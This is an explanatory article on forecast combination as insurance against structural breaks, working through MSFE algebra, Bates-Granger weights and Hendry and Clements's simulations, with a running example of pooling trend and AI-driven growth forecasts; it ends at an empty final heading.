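# Forecast combination as insurance against structural breaks, and what it implies for forecasts of AI-driven growth

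## Forecasts, structural breaks and two views of AI-driven growth

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one, usually by a weighted average. Economists, who also call it pooling, have studied it since the 1960s, and forecasters now apply it to inflation, output, energy demand and the spread of disease. Part of its appeal is that it offers protection when an economy changes in a way that no model allowed for. Someone who relies on several models then stands to lose less than someone who relies only on the wrong one.

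The choice between picking one forecast and combining several matters a good deal for growth under artificial intelligence. Suppose a finance ministry needs a figure for average growth over the next twenty years. One forecaster extends a long record of growth near 2% a year. Another builds a model in which AI takes over more and more of the work people do, including research, and arrives at 8% (both figures are only for illustration). The ministry can pick one forecast, or it can combine them and plan for about 5%. Neither forecaster believes in 5%, but combining may still be justified, depending on how the two models go wrong and how their errors change when the economy changes.

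### Measuring and mixing forecasts

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If the forecast was 2% growth and actual growth was 3%, the error is +1 percentage point. The usual measure of accuracy in this literature is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average of the squared errors. Errors of +1 and −3 give an MSFE of (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so one miss of 6 points adds as much to the sum of squared errors as thirty-six misses of 1 point.

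A misspecified model omits or misstates part of the process it forecasts. For example, a straight line fitted to the output of an economy that grows by a steady percentage is misspecified, and its forecasts fall further below actual output every year. In practice, all economic models are misspecified to some degree.

A combination, or pool, of two forecasts f₁ and f₂ is (1 − w)f₁ + wf₂, where w is the weight on the second. Equal weights set w at one half, while estimated weights are calculated from the forecasts' past errors. The standard example uses two statistical methods' monthly forecasts of the miles that airline passengers flew in 1953. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces the errors. Over the year, one method had a mean squared forecast error (MSFE) of 196 and the other 188, while their simple average had 150. In July the first method's error was −24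 and the second's +10, so the average missed by 7. Forecasters call this bracketing, which means that the outcome falls between the two forecasts and their errors partly cancel. It happened in five of the twelve months. In March both methods forecast too low, by 18 and 24, so the average was too low by 21, which was worse than the better method.

All these are point forecasts, which are single numbers. A density forecast gives a probability distribution, such as a 70% chance of growth between 1% and 3%, a 20% chance of more and a 10% chance of less. Economists often grade a density forecast by its log score, the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual outcome, and a higher score is better. Density forecasts can be pooled too. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, cites an early example from 1969, when Victor Zarnowitz published averages of the histograms that American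 economic statisticians had filled in for inflation and output growth.

Pooling densities gives the ministry more useful information than the single figure of 5%. Suppose the first forecaster's distribution centres on 2% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the second's centres on 8% with a standard deviation of 2. In the formula Wallis gives, the variance of an equally weighted pool is the average of the two variances, here 2.5, plus a term for the distance between the forecasts, here 9. Most of the pool's uncertainty therefore comes from the disagreement between the forecasters. The pooled distribution has two peaks, and 5% lies between them, where the density is low. A planner who sees this knows to prepare for two rather different futures.

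### Three kinds of change

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, so that relationships estimated on past data stop holding. In Britain's 1991–92 recession, for example, output fell by about 2% and unemployment rose from 7% to 10%. In 2008–09 output fell by about 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to about 8%, far less than the roughly 9-point rise implied by scaling up the earlier recession.

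A location shift is a structural break that changes the average level of a variable. Japan's economy, for example, grew by around 4% a year in the 1980s and by around 1% a year over the next three decades. Forecasters who kept the 1980s average in their models would have been too optimistic for decades.

Regime change is a looser term for a shift that may reverse or recur. US consumer prices rose by more than 5% in every year from 1973 to 1982, then by less than 4% in every year from 1992 to 2020, and in mid-2022 annual inflation passed 9%. Data from an old regime can become useful again, which is a reason not to discard a model just because it has forecast poorly for a decade. While a shift is under way, nobody can be sure whether it will be permanent.

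Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, list institutional, political, social, financial, legal and technological change as causes of structural breaks. They add that whether a break occurs depends on the model as well as on the economy. If an equation's coefficients change at some date, a model with constant coefficients has a break, but a model that already includes a switch at that date, with the right coefficients before and after it, does not.

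### Why location shifts do the damage

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have spent much of their careers studying forecast failure, in which forecasts turn out far worse than a model's past record would suggest. They trace forecast errors to seven sources, including faulty model structure and mismeasured data, and call unanticipated location shifts "the key culprit" in poor forecast performance.

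For example, suppose a forecaster believes that growth averages 2% and that half of any departure from 2% carries over into the following year. After a year of 4% growth, she forecasts 3%. Now suppose the true average rises to 5% while the carry-over stays the same. Ignoring random noise, growth goes from 2% to 3.5%, then 4.25%, then about 4.6%. Her forecasts for those three years are 2%, 2.75% and about 3.1%, each 1.5 points too low. New data raise her forecasts, but the error will persist for as long as her model assumes that growth returns to 2%.

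If the average instead stays at 2% and the carry-over vanishes, her forecasts miss in both directions and the errors average zero. If the noise in growth has a variance of 1, this break raises her MSFE from 1 to 1.25, whereas the location shift raises it from 1 to 3.25.

The same reasoning explains why a misspecified model can forecast adequately for years. Leaving out a relevant variable makes forecasts less precise, but they stay right on average as long as the variable's mean doesn't change, because the model's constant term absorbs its typical effect. If that mean shifts, the forecasts become biased.

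Part of this thesis is arithmetic. Forecast errors can stay on the same side for a long time only if the average outcome differs from the average forecast, and a location shift creates such a difference. (A model with the wrong average from the start has the same problem, though careful testing on past data ought to reveal it.) How often economies undergo location shifts is an empirical question. Other breaks can also do harm. Clements and Hendry note that a change in how one variable responds to another can be hard to detect and barely affect forecasts, yet mislead a government that sets policy by the old response.

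### The trend view and the mechanistic view

The trend view forecasts growth by fitting a pattern to past output and extending it, without a theory of why the pattern held. Its supporters can point out that earlier technologies, such as electricity and computers, did not move growth in the richest economies very far from its long-run path.

The mechanistic view derives growth from a model of how AI changes production and research: which tasks machines take over, how much investment follows, and whether faster research speeds up growth further. Such a model can yield a growth rate that no economy has recorded. The result depends heavily on the equations its builder chose, which can't yet be tested against a largely automated economy because none has existed.

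A lasting acceleration caused by AI would be a location shift for the trend view. The mechanistic view is an attempt to model that shift in advance, so if its equations are right, the acceleration would not be a structural break for that model. But the equations may be wrong, and the acceleration may come at another date, be much weaker, or never happen. The two approaches therefore appear to be misspecified in different ways, which is the situation in which econometricians have found combining forecasts most promising.

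### From stable averages to breaks

The idea of averaging judgements is older than econometrics. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces it at least to Francis Galton, who in 1906 came across a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The median of the 787 guesses was within nine pounds of the true weight. In 1963 the statistician George Barnard reported that a simple average of two forecasts of airline traffic was more accurate than either. John Bates and Clive Granger turned averaging into a general method in 1969, with weights that minimise the expected squared error of the combined forecast.

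Their result might seem counter-intuitive, as Wallis remarks, because it means that mixing in an inferior forecast can improve a better one. The basic derivation assumes that each forecast is right on average and that the typical size of its errors does not change. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, records, however, that Bates and Granger expected the relative performance of forecasts to vary over time and suggested several ways of letting the weights vary with it.

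The method spread quickly. By 2021, nearly 14% of all published forecasting papers concerned combination, according to Wang and colleagues. It was less clear why combination worked so well. If one model matched the economy's true process, and that process stayed constant, combining its forecasts with any others could only make them worse. The success of combination therefore suggested that the models were incomplete or that the process was changing.

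*Pooling of Forecasts* (Hendry and Clements, working paper 2002, journal version 2004) combines the two explanations. Each of its models omits a variable that matters, and occasionally the mean of an omitted variable shifts. A model that did well for years then does badly, and a later shift in another variable may do the same to its rival. Over many such episodes, the average of the two forecasts can beat both, because its errors never swing as far. The argument works best for an outside-variable break, in which a variable that drives the target shifts but the target's own equation stays the same. After an own-equation break, in which that equation changes, the models usually fail in the same direction and the benefit of averaging is much less certain.

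Hendry and Clements also re-examined one of Bates and Granger's examples, an index of British gas, electricity and water output from 1950 to 1965. The squared errors summed to 263.3 for a straight-line trend and 84.4 for an exponential trend. A mixture with a weight of 0.16 on the straight line, which one could choose only with hindsight, reduced the sum to 78.8. They found that the exponential trend had overshot in every year from 1955 to 1961, while the straight line fell badly short from 1962 onwards. When they corrected each forecast for its average past error, the exponential trend alone reached 77.0, and no mixture with positive weights on both did better. Pooling had worked here by offsetting two persistent biases, much as the theory predicts, but correcting the exponential trend alone worked slightly better.

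Their account has not settled the question. Hendry and Clements only "suspect" that shifts in omitted variables explain combination's record in practice better than misspecification in a stable economy does. In *Forecast Combinations*, Timmermann (2006) described the reasons for the success of simple averages as poorly understood. He listed instability as one possible reason, along with misspecification and the error from estimating weights on too little data.

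### What "insurance" means here

Hendry and Clements write that averaging forecasts guarantees "insurance". Averaging loses a little accuracy if there is no structural break, but it makes the worst-case error smaller. The ministry's choice between 2% and 8% illustrates this trade-off, assuming growth will be one or the other.

| Weight on the 8% forecast | Combined forecast | Squared error if growth is 2% | Squared error if growth is 8% |
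|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0 | 36 |
| 10% | 2.6% | 0.36 | 29.2 |
| 25% | 3.5% | 2.25 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 5.0% | 9 | 9 |

Giving the higher forecast a weight of 10% adds only 0.36 to the squared error if growth stays at 2%, and reduces it by nearly 7 if growth rises to 8%. Raising the weight from 25% to 50% adds 6.75 in the first case and removes about 11 in the second. The loss is thus fairly described as "a little accuracy" when the weight on the second forecast is small or the two forecasts are close together, but not when forecasts 6 points apart are weighted equally. Anyone who thinks an acceleration very unlikely would have reason to reject an equal split.

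With weights between zero and one, a combined point forecast can never miss by more than the worst forecast in the pool, but it can still miss by a lot. If growth fell to −1%, both forecasters would be too high and the equal mixture would be off by 6 points, twice the error of the trend forecast alone. Hendry and Clements warn that most forecasts fail in the same direction when an unexpected break occurs during the period they cover. Clements and Hendry compare pooling to holding a portfolio of shares, where diversifying helps only to the extent that the shares do not all fall together.

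## Why averaging two imperfect forecasts limits the error

The protection from averaging begins with an algebraic result that holds for any single outcome in any economy. Whether the average can also beat the best forecast in the pool depends on how the forecasts' errors are related, which is easiest to see in a stable economy, where the process that generates the data doesn't change.

### The identity for one outcome

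Call the outcome y and the forecasts f₁ and f₂, with errors e₁ = y − f₁ and e₂ = y − f₂. Because the weights add up to one, the error of the combined forecast is the weighted average of the two errors, (1 − w)e₁ + we₂. Its square is

(1 − w)²e₁² + w²e₂² + 2w(1 − w)e₁e₂

The product in the last term can be rewritten, since 2e₁e₂ = e₁² + e₂² − (e₁ − e₂)². The outcome cancels from e₁ − e₂, which leaves only the gap between the forecasts. Collecting terms gives

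squared error of the combination = (1 − w)e₁² + we₂² − w(1 − w)(f₁ − f₂)²

The first two terms are the weighted average of the squared errors. The third is the spread of the forecasts, measured as the weighted average of their squared distances from the combined forecast. The same identity holds for any number of forecasts.

The ministry has forecasts of 2% and 8% and weights them equally, so its combined forecast is 5%. If growth turns out to be 3%, the squared errors of the two forecasts are 1 and 25, with an average of 13. Each forecast lies 3 points from their mean, so the spread is 9. The identity gives a squared error of 13 − 9 = 4 for the combined forecast, which matches its miss of 2 points. If growth turns out to be 10%, the squared errors are 64 and 4, their average is 34, and the combined forecast's squared error is 34 − 9 = 25.

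The spread is 9 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the outcome. The ministry can therefore work out in advance how much better the average forecast will do than one picked by coin toss, whose expected squared error is the mean of the two forecasts' squared errors. It can't work out how large either error will be. Wide disagreement makes the advantage large, but it also means at least one forecaster is badly wrong.

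The combined forecast's squared error equals a weighted average of the two forecasts' squared errors, minus a term that is never negative. That average can't exceed the larger squared error, so the combination is never less accurate than the worse forecast, even on a single occasion. This requires no assumptions about probabilities, unbiased models or a constant economy, so it still holds after a structural break.

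Averaging is guaranteed to limit the error only if the weights are between zero and one. Suppose a ministry has growth forecasts of 2% and 8% and gives them weights of 1.5 and −0.5, for a combined forecast of −1%. If growth came in at 5%, each forecast would miss by 3 points and the combination by 6.

The guarantee also depends on which forecasts are averaged. If the ministry added a third forecast of 30%, the equally weighted average would rise to 13.3%, and with actual growth of 2% the error would grow from 3 percentage points to more than 11. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) point out in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that a single bad enough forecast can increase the error of a simple average without limit.

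*Intuitions About Combining Opinions* reports experiments in which participants commonly believed that averaging two people's estimates is no more accurate than picking one at random. This mistake became less common when the two estimates more often fell on opposite sides of the truth.

### When the average beats the better forecast

Forecasters would like a combined forecast to beat the better of the two individual forecasts, not just the worse one. On a single occasion this is impossible if both are too high or both are too low, because the combined forecast lies between them and is therefore further from the outcome than the nearer one.

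With bracketing, it depends on the sizes of the errors. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, illustrate this with a true value of 100 and a first estimate of 110:

- A second estimate of 120 gives an average of 115. That is worse than the first estimate, because both are too high.
- A second estimate of 80 gives an average of 95, which halves the first estimate's error even though the second estimate is twice as far out.
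- A second estimate of 70 gives an average of 90, exactly as far from the truth as 110.

At 70, the second error is three times the first. So with equal weights and errors of opposite sign, the average is more accurate than the better forecast whenever the larger error is less than three times the smaller. For the ministry, 5% is the most accurate of the three figures if growth ends up between 3.5% and 6.5%, the middle half of the gap between the forecasts. If growth ends up between 2% and 3.5%, the trend forecast is closer than the average, even though the outcome still falls between the two forecasts.

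If the two errors have opposite signs and the less accurate forecast has weight w, the combination beats the more accurate forecast as long as the larger error is less than (2 − w)/w times the smaller one. That limit is 7 times for a weight of 25% and 19 times for a weight of 10%. A small weight on an outlying forecast is therefore fairly safe in this case, though it also reduces the error less.

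Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students to date 40 historical events and later to estimate the same dates again. When students just guessed twice, their two estimates bracketed the true date, meaning they fell on opposite sides of it, only 7.9% of the time. The rate was 13.6% when students first had to think of reasons their original answer might be wrong, and 17.6% for estimates from two different people. Averaging a student's estimate with another person's reduced the student's typical error by about 7%, compared with 4% for averaging it with the student's own reconsidered guess and 0.3% for averaging it with a plain repeat.

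Evidence from dating historical events may not carry over to economic forecasting, but Wang and colleagues also say that forecasters' errors rarely fall on opposite sides of the outcome in practice, because forecasters tend to use overlapping data and similar methods. The two airline methods bracketed the outcome in five of the twelve months of 1953, which seems to be a favourable case.

### The Bates-Granger weight

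Someone who forecasts every month cares about the average squared error over many months, the MSFE. The identity also holds for these averages, with an MSFE in place of each squared error and the average spread in place of the spread. In the airline example, the two methods' MSFEs average 192, which exceeds the MSFE of the simple average of their forecasts by 42, the average spread.

Bates and Granger's weight makes this average as small as possible. Because they assumed unbiased forecasts, each forecast's MSFE equals the variance of its errors. Write σ₁² and σ₂² for the two error variances and ρ for the correlation between the errors. The variance of the combined error is

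(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve (except when the two errors are always identical). Setting its slope to zero gives the best weight on the second forecast:

w* = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If the errors are uncorrelated, this reduces to σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂²), so each forecast's weight is inversely proportional to its error variance. The best combination can't have a larger error variance than the better forecast, since a forecaster could always put all the weight on the better forecast. Wang and colleagues note that Newbold and Granger extended the method to more than two forecasts in 1974. The best combination still can't have a larger error variance than the best single forecast in that case.

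The correlation between the two forecasts' errors matters as much as the variances of those errors. Suppose the first forecast has an error variance of 1 and the second has an error variance of 4.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the second forecast | Error variance with that weight | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
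| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

When one forecast has four times the error variance of another and their errors are uncorrelated, the best combination gives the worse forecast a fifth of the weight and has 20% less error variance than the better forecast alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the worse forecast adds nothing. At 0.8, its best weight is negative, because its errors resemble a magnified version of the better forecast's and subtracting some of them helps. But a negative weight removes the guarantee against the worst case, and all of these weights assume the forecaster knows the variances and the correlation, which in practice she has to estimate with some error.

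The equal-weight average does worse than the better forecast in three of the four rows, but never worse than the weaker one. It beats the better forecast only if σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂ is less than 3σ₁². With uncorrelated errors, this means the weaker forecast's variance must be less than three times the better forecast's. With a correlation of 0.9, the weaker forecast's typical error (the standard deviation) can be only about 5% larger than the better forecast's.

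Adding more forecasts doesn't remove the error they share. *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations* (Käso, 2020) gives the error variance of an equally weighted pool of N unbiased forecasts as 1/N times their average error variance plus (N − 1)/N times the average covariance between their errors. With ten forecasts, the average covariance gets 90% of the weight. If every forecast has an error variance of 1 and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, averaging two forecasts lowers the variance to 0.8 and averaging ten lowers it to 0.64, but adding more forecasts of the same kind can't bring it below 0.6. Käso, too, expects positive correlations in most cases, because forecasters use similar models and data. A pool of ten trend extrapolations would therefore probably offer much less protection than a pool of ten forecasts with uncorrelated errors.

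### When each model leaves something out

The formulas so far take the errors as given. Hendry and Clements derive them from models that each omit a variable. In their stable economy, two variables drive the target:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise

Everything here is a departure from its own average. One forecaster uses only x₁ and the other only x₂. If the two variables are uncorrelated, the first forecaster's error is β₂x₂ plus the noise, and the second's is β₁x₁ plus the same noise. The variance of the omitted part is the model's specification-error variance. Call it A for the more accurate model and B for the less accurate one, and let N now stand for the variance of the noise. The MSFEs are then:

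- more accurate model: N + A
- less accurate model: N + B
- equally weighted average: N + (A + B)/4

The average always beats the less accurate model, because (A + B)/4 is less than B. It beats the more accurate one if A is more than one third of B. With N = 1, A = 1 and B = 2, the models' MSFEs are 2 and 3 and the average's is 1.75. If B is 4 instead, the models' MSFEs are 2 and 5 and the average's is 2.25, which is higher than the more accurate model's.

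This "one third" differs from the one in the bracketing rule, which compares the sizes of two errors on one occasion, and only when they have opposite signs. Hendry and Clements's condition compares variances over many occasions, whatever the signs, so a ratio of three means that typical specification errors differ by a factor of only about 1.7.

Their condition also does not apply to published MSFEs, which include noise that affects both forecasts equally and that averaging cannot remove. With N = 10, A = 1 and B = 5, the MSFEs are 11 and 15. These look close enough for averaging to help, but the average has an MSFE of 11.5, which is worse than the better forecast's 11.

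Correlation between the two variables can make averaging more or less effective. Suppose both raise the target and tend to move together, like investment and hiring in a boom. When x₂ is unusually low given x₁, x₁ is unusually high given x₂. The forecast based on x₁ is then too high and the one based on x₂ too low, so apart from the noise, they tend to fall on either side of the outcome. If both coefficients and both variances equal 1, a correlation of 0.5 between the variables gives each forecast a specification-error variance of 0.75 and the average only 0.19. With a correlation of −0.5, the variance is still 0.75 for each forecast, but 0.56 for the average.

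In a stable economy, though, a single model with both variables does better than an average of the two forecasts, at least until the economy shifts. Hendry and Clements stress that such a model would match the true process and leave only the noise. Qian and colleagues show that combining forecasts can sometimes do as well if the weights don't have to add up to one. In their example with two uncorrelated variables, the best combination gives each forecast a weight of 1, which adds up the two partial effects. However, such weights don't guarantee a limit on the error in the worst case.

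### Improvement and adaptation

In that example each model captures part of the truth, so the forecaster can look for a mixture that beats every forecast in the pool. Yang, in *Aggregating regression procedures to improve performance*, called this combining for improvement. Sometimes, though, one model is about as good as any forecast can be, but the forecaster doesn't know which. The aim then is to do about as well as the best single forecast without having to identify it, which Yang called combining for adaptation.

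Qian and colleagues give an example of each. In the adaptation example, one variable drives the target. The first forecaster uses it and the second forecasts the historical average. If the variable's effect and the noise each have a variance of 1, the two forecasters' mean squared forecast errors (MSFEs) approach 1 and 2 over a long period, and the MSFE of their simple average approaches 1.25. More data doesn't reduce this 25% loss relative to the better forecaster, because the weights stay equal. In the improvement example, each forecaster uses one of two uncorrelated variables. Under the same assumptions, each has an MSFE of 2 and their average has 1.5, while adding the two forecasts together, with a weight of 1 on each, gives 1.

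Improvement aims for the best mixture of forecasts, which can't be worse than the best single forecast. But nobody knows the best mixture in advance, and searching for it adds squared error from choosing the wrong weights. With K forecasts and T periods of past data, Qian and colleagues put the extra squared error at roughly log(K)/T for adaptation. For improvement, it is roughly K × log(1 + T/K)/T when T is larger than K², with a different formula for shorter records.

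With ten forecasts and 200 periods, the penalty is about 0.012 for adaptation and 0.15 for improvement, ignoring the constants that multiply both formulas. Those constants may differ, so the thirteenfold ratio is only a rough guide. But Yang proves that no method can avoid the larger penalty in general, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and warns that a forecaster may incur it "for nothing" if no mixture beats the best forecast.

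Qian and colleagues simulated both examples. They built the models on 60 observations and used the next 40 to produce and combine forecasts, with the last 20 as the test. They compared AFTER, a method designed for adaptation that moves weight towards forecasts with smaller past errors, with a method designed for improvement that fits the weights by linear regression. In the adaptation example, AFTER consistently beat regression. In the improvement example, AFTER did worse than the simple average, and regression did best when the variables explained much of the variation in the target. When the variables explained little, regression did worse than the simple average in both examples. A later paper by Qian, Rolling and colleagues, *Combining Forecasts for Universally Optimal Performance*, found much the same pattern in a second pair of simulations and proposed a statistical test for whether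 improvement is possible.

It isn't obvious which situation the ministry is in. If AI automates research and office work but slow construction or scarce energy holds back the rest of the economy, each forecaster may be partly right, and a figure between 2% and 8% could be more accurate than either forecast. If growth will be close to either 2% or 8%, one forecaster is nearly right and a forecast of 5% will miss by about 3 points. A long record of forecast errors would help tell these cases apart, but forecasts of average growth over twenty years produce only one error every twenty years.

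## What happens to the average when the economy shifts

In a stable economy with two uncorrelated variables, the average of two one-variable models beats both if the variances of their specification errors differ by less than a factor of three. A structural break changes those errors, so it can move a pair of models into or out of that range. Hendry and Clements work through an outside-variable break that shifts the mean of one of the two variables.

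### A shift in one variable

Their variables are abstract, but the algebra is easier to follow with a concrete case. Suppose inflation depends on import prices, w, and wages, z:

y = w + z + noise

Each variable is a departure from its past average, and both coefficients equal 1. Import prices and wages act with a lag, so forecasters already know w and z when they forecast. One forecaster uses only import prices and the other only wages. For now, w and z are uncorrelated.

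Then the average of z rises by τ, too late for either forecaster's estimated coefficients to reflect it. The import-price model contains no information about wages and misses the shift entirely. Its forecasts are too low by τ on average, which adds τ² to its MSFE. The wage model takes the higher wages as an input and passes them on correctly. The combined forecast is too low by half of τ, which adds a quarter of τ². With N for the variance of the noise, the three MSFEs are:

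- import-price model: N + var(z) + τ²
- wage model: N + var(w)
- equally weighted average: N + [var(w) + var(z) + τ²]/4

If τ is zero, these formulas reduce to those for the stable economy. The shift has the same effect on accuracy as raising the variance of the omitted variable from var(z) to var(z) + τ². With N = 1, var(w) = 2 and var(z) = 1, the MSFEs are as follows.

| Shift in wages (τ) | Import-price model | Wage model | Average |
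|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

Before the shift, the import-price model is the more accurate of the two, because wages vary less than import prices and leaving wages out adds less error. The ranking reverses once τ² exceeds var(w) − var(z), which here means a shift of more than 1. A forecaster who had chosen the import-price model for its better record would then be using the less accurate model.

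The average beats the import-price model if var(w) is less than three times var(z) + τ². It beats the wage model if var(w) is more than a third of var(z) + τ². It therefore beats both when

⅓[var(z) + τ²] < var(w) < 3[var(z) + τ²]

In the example, this holds for any shift up to about 2.2.

A moderate break can make the average more accurate than either model, even if one model was more accurate before the break. Suppose var(w) is 5 instead of 2. Without a shift, the import-price model has an MSFE of 2, the wage model 6 and the average 2.5, so the import-price model is the most accurate. With a shift of 1, the figures are 3, 6 and 2.75, so the average is the most accurate.

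A large enough break makes the average less accurate than the model that includes the shifted variable. In the table, a shift of 3 in wages raises the average's MSFE to 4, above the wage model's 3. Someone who knew that wages were about to shift would do better using the wage model alone. Without that knowledge, the average still limits the damage, since the shift adds 9 to the import-price model's MSFE and only 2.25 to the average's. However large the break, the average has a lower MSFE than the model that omits the shifted variable.

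Hendry and Clements conclude that there is "a wide range over which averaging will dominate". The upper limit of that range is nine times the lower one when measured as variance, but only three times when measured as standard deviation. We can't tell from the algebra how often real pairs of models fall within that range.

A model with both variables would do better than any of these forecasts, because its MSFE would stay at N however far wages shifted. Hendry and Clements accept that pooling the information should beat pooling the forecasts after any outside-variable break. Clements and Hendry later qualified this, because a shift in one variable also disturbs the past correlations that an estimated two-variable model relies on. They add that large general models tend not to forecast better in practice, and suspect this is partly because some models withstand breaks better than others. The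 argument for averaging therefore matters most when nobody has a full model that works.

### When the two variables used to move together

Correlation between the variables changes the result a good deal. Suppose wages have a standard deviation of 1, import prices have one of 1.5, and their correlation is 0.75. In past data, a wage rise of 1 then came with an average rise in import prices of 1.125. The wage model leaves out import prices, so its coefficient on wages includes both effects and is 2.125 instead of 1.

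If average wages rise by 1 and average import prices don't change, inflation rises by 1. The wage model forecasts a rise of 2.125, which is too high by 1.125, while the import-price model forecasts no change, which is too low by 1. The average of the two forecasts is too high by only about 0.06.

Write r for the correlation and π for the amount by which w usually rose when z rose by 1, so that π equals r times the standard deviation of w divided by that of z. The MSFEs become:

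- import-price model: N + (1 − r²)var(z) + τ²
- wage model: N + (1 − r²)var(w) + π²τ²
- equally weighted average: N + (1 − r²)[var(w) + var(z) − 2cov(w, z)]/4 + (1 − π)²τ²/4

For a very large shift, only the terms in τ² matter, and the average beats both models if π lies between one third and 3. This is the bracketing rule again, because the shift makes the import-price model's forecasts too low by τ and the wage model's too high by πτ.

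So after a large break, the model containing the shifted variable forecasts better only if the two variables were weakly related. When π is above 1, the shift worsens the wage model's forecast more than the import-price model's, even though only the wage model contains wages. When π is negative, both models' forecasts are too low and averaging can't cancel the errors.

### What the simulations found

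These formulas leave out the error in estimated coefficients, which can be large when records are short. Hendry and Clements therefore simulated 50,000 histories for each experiment. In most experiments, they set the true coefficients to 1 and the noise variance to 0.16, estimated the two models on 20 periods, and forecast the next one. They compared equal weights with Bates and Granger's formula, whose weights they estimated from each model's past fit. The figures below come from the 2002 working paper. In the abstract of the 2004 journal version, Hendry and Clements make the same claims about averaging but write "location shifts" instead of "deterministic shifts".

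The table shows MSFEs from six experiments. In all six, z has a standard deviation of 1, while w has a standard deviation of 1.5 in the first four rows and 1 in the last two.

| Correlation of w and z | Shift in z | Model with z only | Model with w only | Equal weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2.52 | 1.64 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
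| 0.75 | 2 | 6.50 | 4.64 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| −0.75 | 1 | 2.54 | 1.64 | 1.94 | 1.49 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.28 | 2.24 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.47 | 5.25 | 1.76 | 1.83 |

With a correlation of 0.75, a shift of 2 multiplies the error of each single model by more than five but barely changes the error of their average. The average does this well largely because the experiments use the standard deviations and correlation of the wage example, which make π 1.125, very close to the value of 1 at which the two biases cancel exactly.

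When the correlation is −0.75, the two models' forecasts are too low by 1.13 and 1.01 on average, and the equal-weighted forecast is too low by 1.07. Its MSFE falls between theirs. Averaging would have been a poor choice in this economy even without a shift, because the formulas give it an MSFE of 0.76 in that case, compared with 0.60 for the model with w.

The last two rows confirm the limits for uncorrelated variables. With both variances equal to 1, the average should beat both models as long as 1 + τ² is less than 3, which is true for a shift of 1 but not for a shift of 2. In the simulations, the average does best after the smaller shift and loses to the model with z after the larger one.

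Estimated weights do slightly better than equal weights when the economy doesn't shift, but after a shift they do worse in four of the five cases, because the best weights for the old economy aren't the best for the new one. The exception is the case with negative correlation. There, the estimated weight on the model with w averaged 1.11, so the other weight averaged below zero and the worst-case guarantee didn't apply.

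The effect of a shift depends on how much the variables normally vary. In a further set of experiments, nine-tenths of any departure from the mean carried over to the next period, which made the variances about five times as large. With uncorrelated variables and a shift of 2, the average had previously done worse than the model with z, but now it beat both models, with an MSFE of 4.05 against 6.90 and 9.10.

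Hendry and Clements also let both variables shift at once. The most dramatic result came when the correlation was 0.75, z rose by 2 and w fell by 3. The target fell by 1, while the model with z forecast a rise of about 4 and the model with w forecast a fall of about 4. Their MSFEs were 27.61 and 10.95, compared with 1.37 for the average. When the variables were uncorrelated and both rose, z by 1 and w by 2, both models' forecasts were too low. The average's MSFE was 2.97, compared with 2.49 for the model with w and 5.01 for the model with z.

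### Breaks that take turns

After a single large break, the average is often the second-best forecast. But it can still be more accurate over a longer period if different variables shift at different times. In the first example, the variables were uncorrelated, and in normal times the import-price model had an MSFE of 2 and the wage model 3. Suppose wages shift by 3 in one episode and import prices shift by 3 in a later one, after the forecasters have re-estimated their models and absorbed the first shift.

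| Episode | Import-price model | Wage model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages shift by 3 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Import prices shift by 3 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Mean of the two episodes | 6.5 | 7.5 | 4 |

In each episode, one of the two models is more accurate than the average, but over both episodes the average has a much lower mean squared forecast error than either model. A forecaster who switched to whichever model had done better in the last episode would have used the wage model in the second and fared worst.

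Much the same applies to variables that don't belong in a model. If a forecaster wrongly includes house prices in her model of inflation and average house prices jump, her forecasts will jump even though inflation hasn't changed. A later shift in an irrelevant variable in a rival's model may distort his forecasts in the same way. Averaging the two sets of forecasts reduces both errors.

Hendry and Clements argue that the average must perform best in some cases, because individual models swing from good performance to bad, but they don't derive how often or in what order the breaks must come for this to happen. They also consider estimated weights risky because of these swings, since a model may have a high weight only because the break that would harm its forecasts hasn't happened yet.

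*Forecast Combinations* (Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann, 2010) models a target that follows one hidden factor with probability p and a second factor the rest of the time. Two forecasters each track a different factor. If the factors are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the forecasters track them equally well, the paper's condition for the average to beat both forecasters is met when p is between about 37% and 63%.

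Suppose each factor has a variance of 1 and there is no other noise. If each regime holds half the time, both forecasters have an MSFE of 0.75 and the average has 0.63. If the first regime holds 80% of the time, the forecaster who tracks its factor has an MSFE of 0.36 and the average has 0.49. Insurance against a rare regime therefore costs accuracy overall in this model. (The regime is drawn afresh each period, so the model describes frequent switching better than one lasting break.)

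Their model also shows that averaging can help even when the target's own equation changes. When the regime changes, the target stops responding to one factor and starts responding to the other. Averaging helps because each regime suits one of the forecasters.

Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann also simulated economies based on American data to see whether breaks could explain combination's good record. Simulations without breaks couldn't reproduce that record, and adding breaks brought the results only "modestly closer" to it. They call instability a partial explanation, which gives limited support to Hendry and Clements's suspicion that shifts explain why combination succeeds.

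### Breaks that hit every model at once

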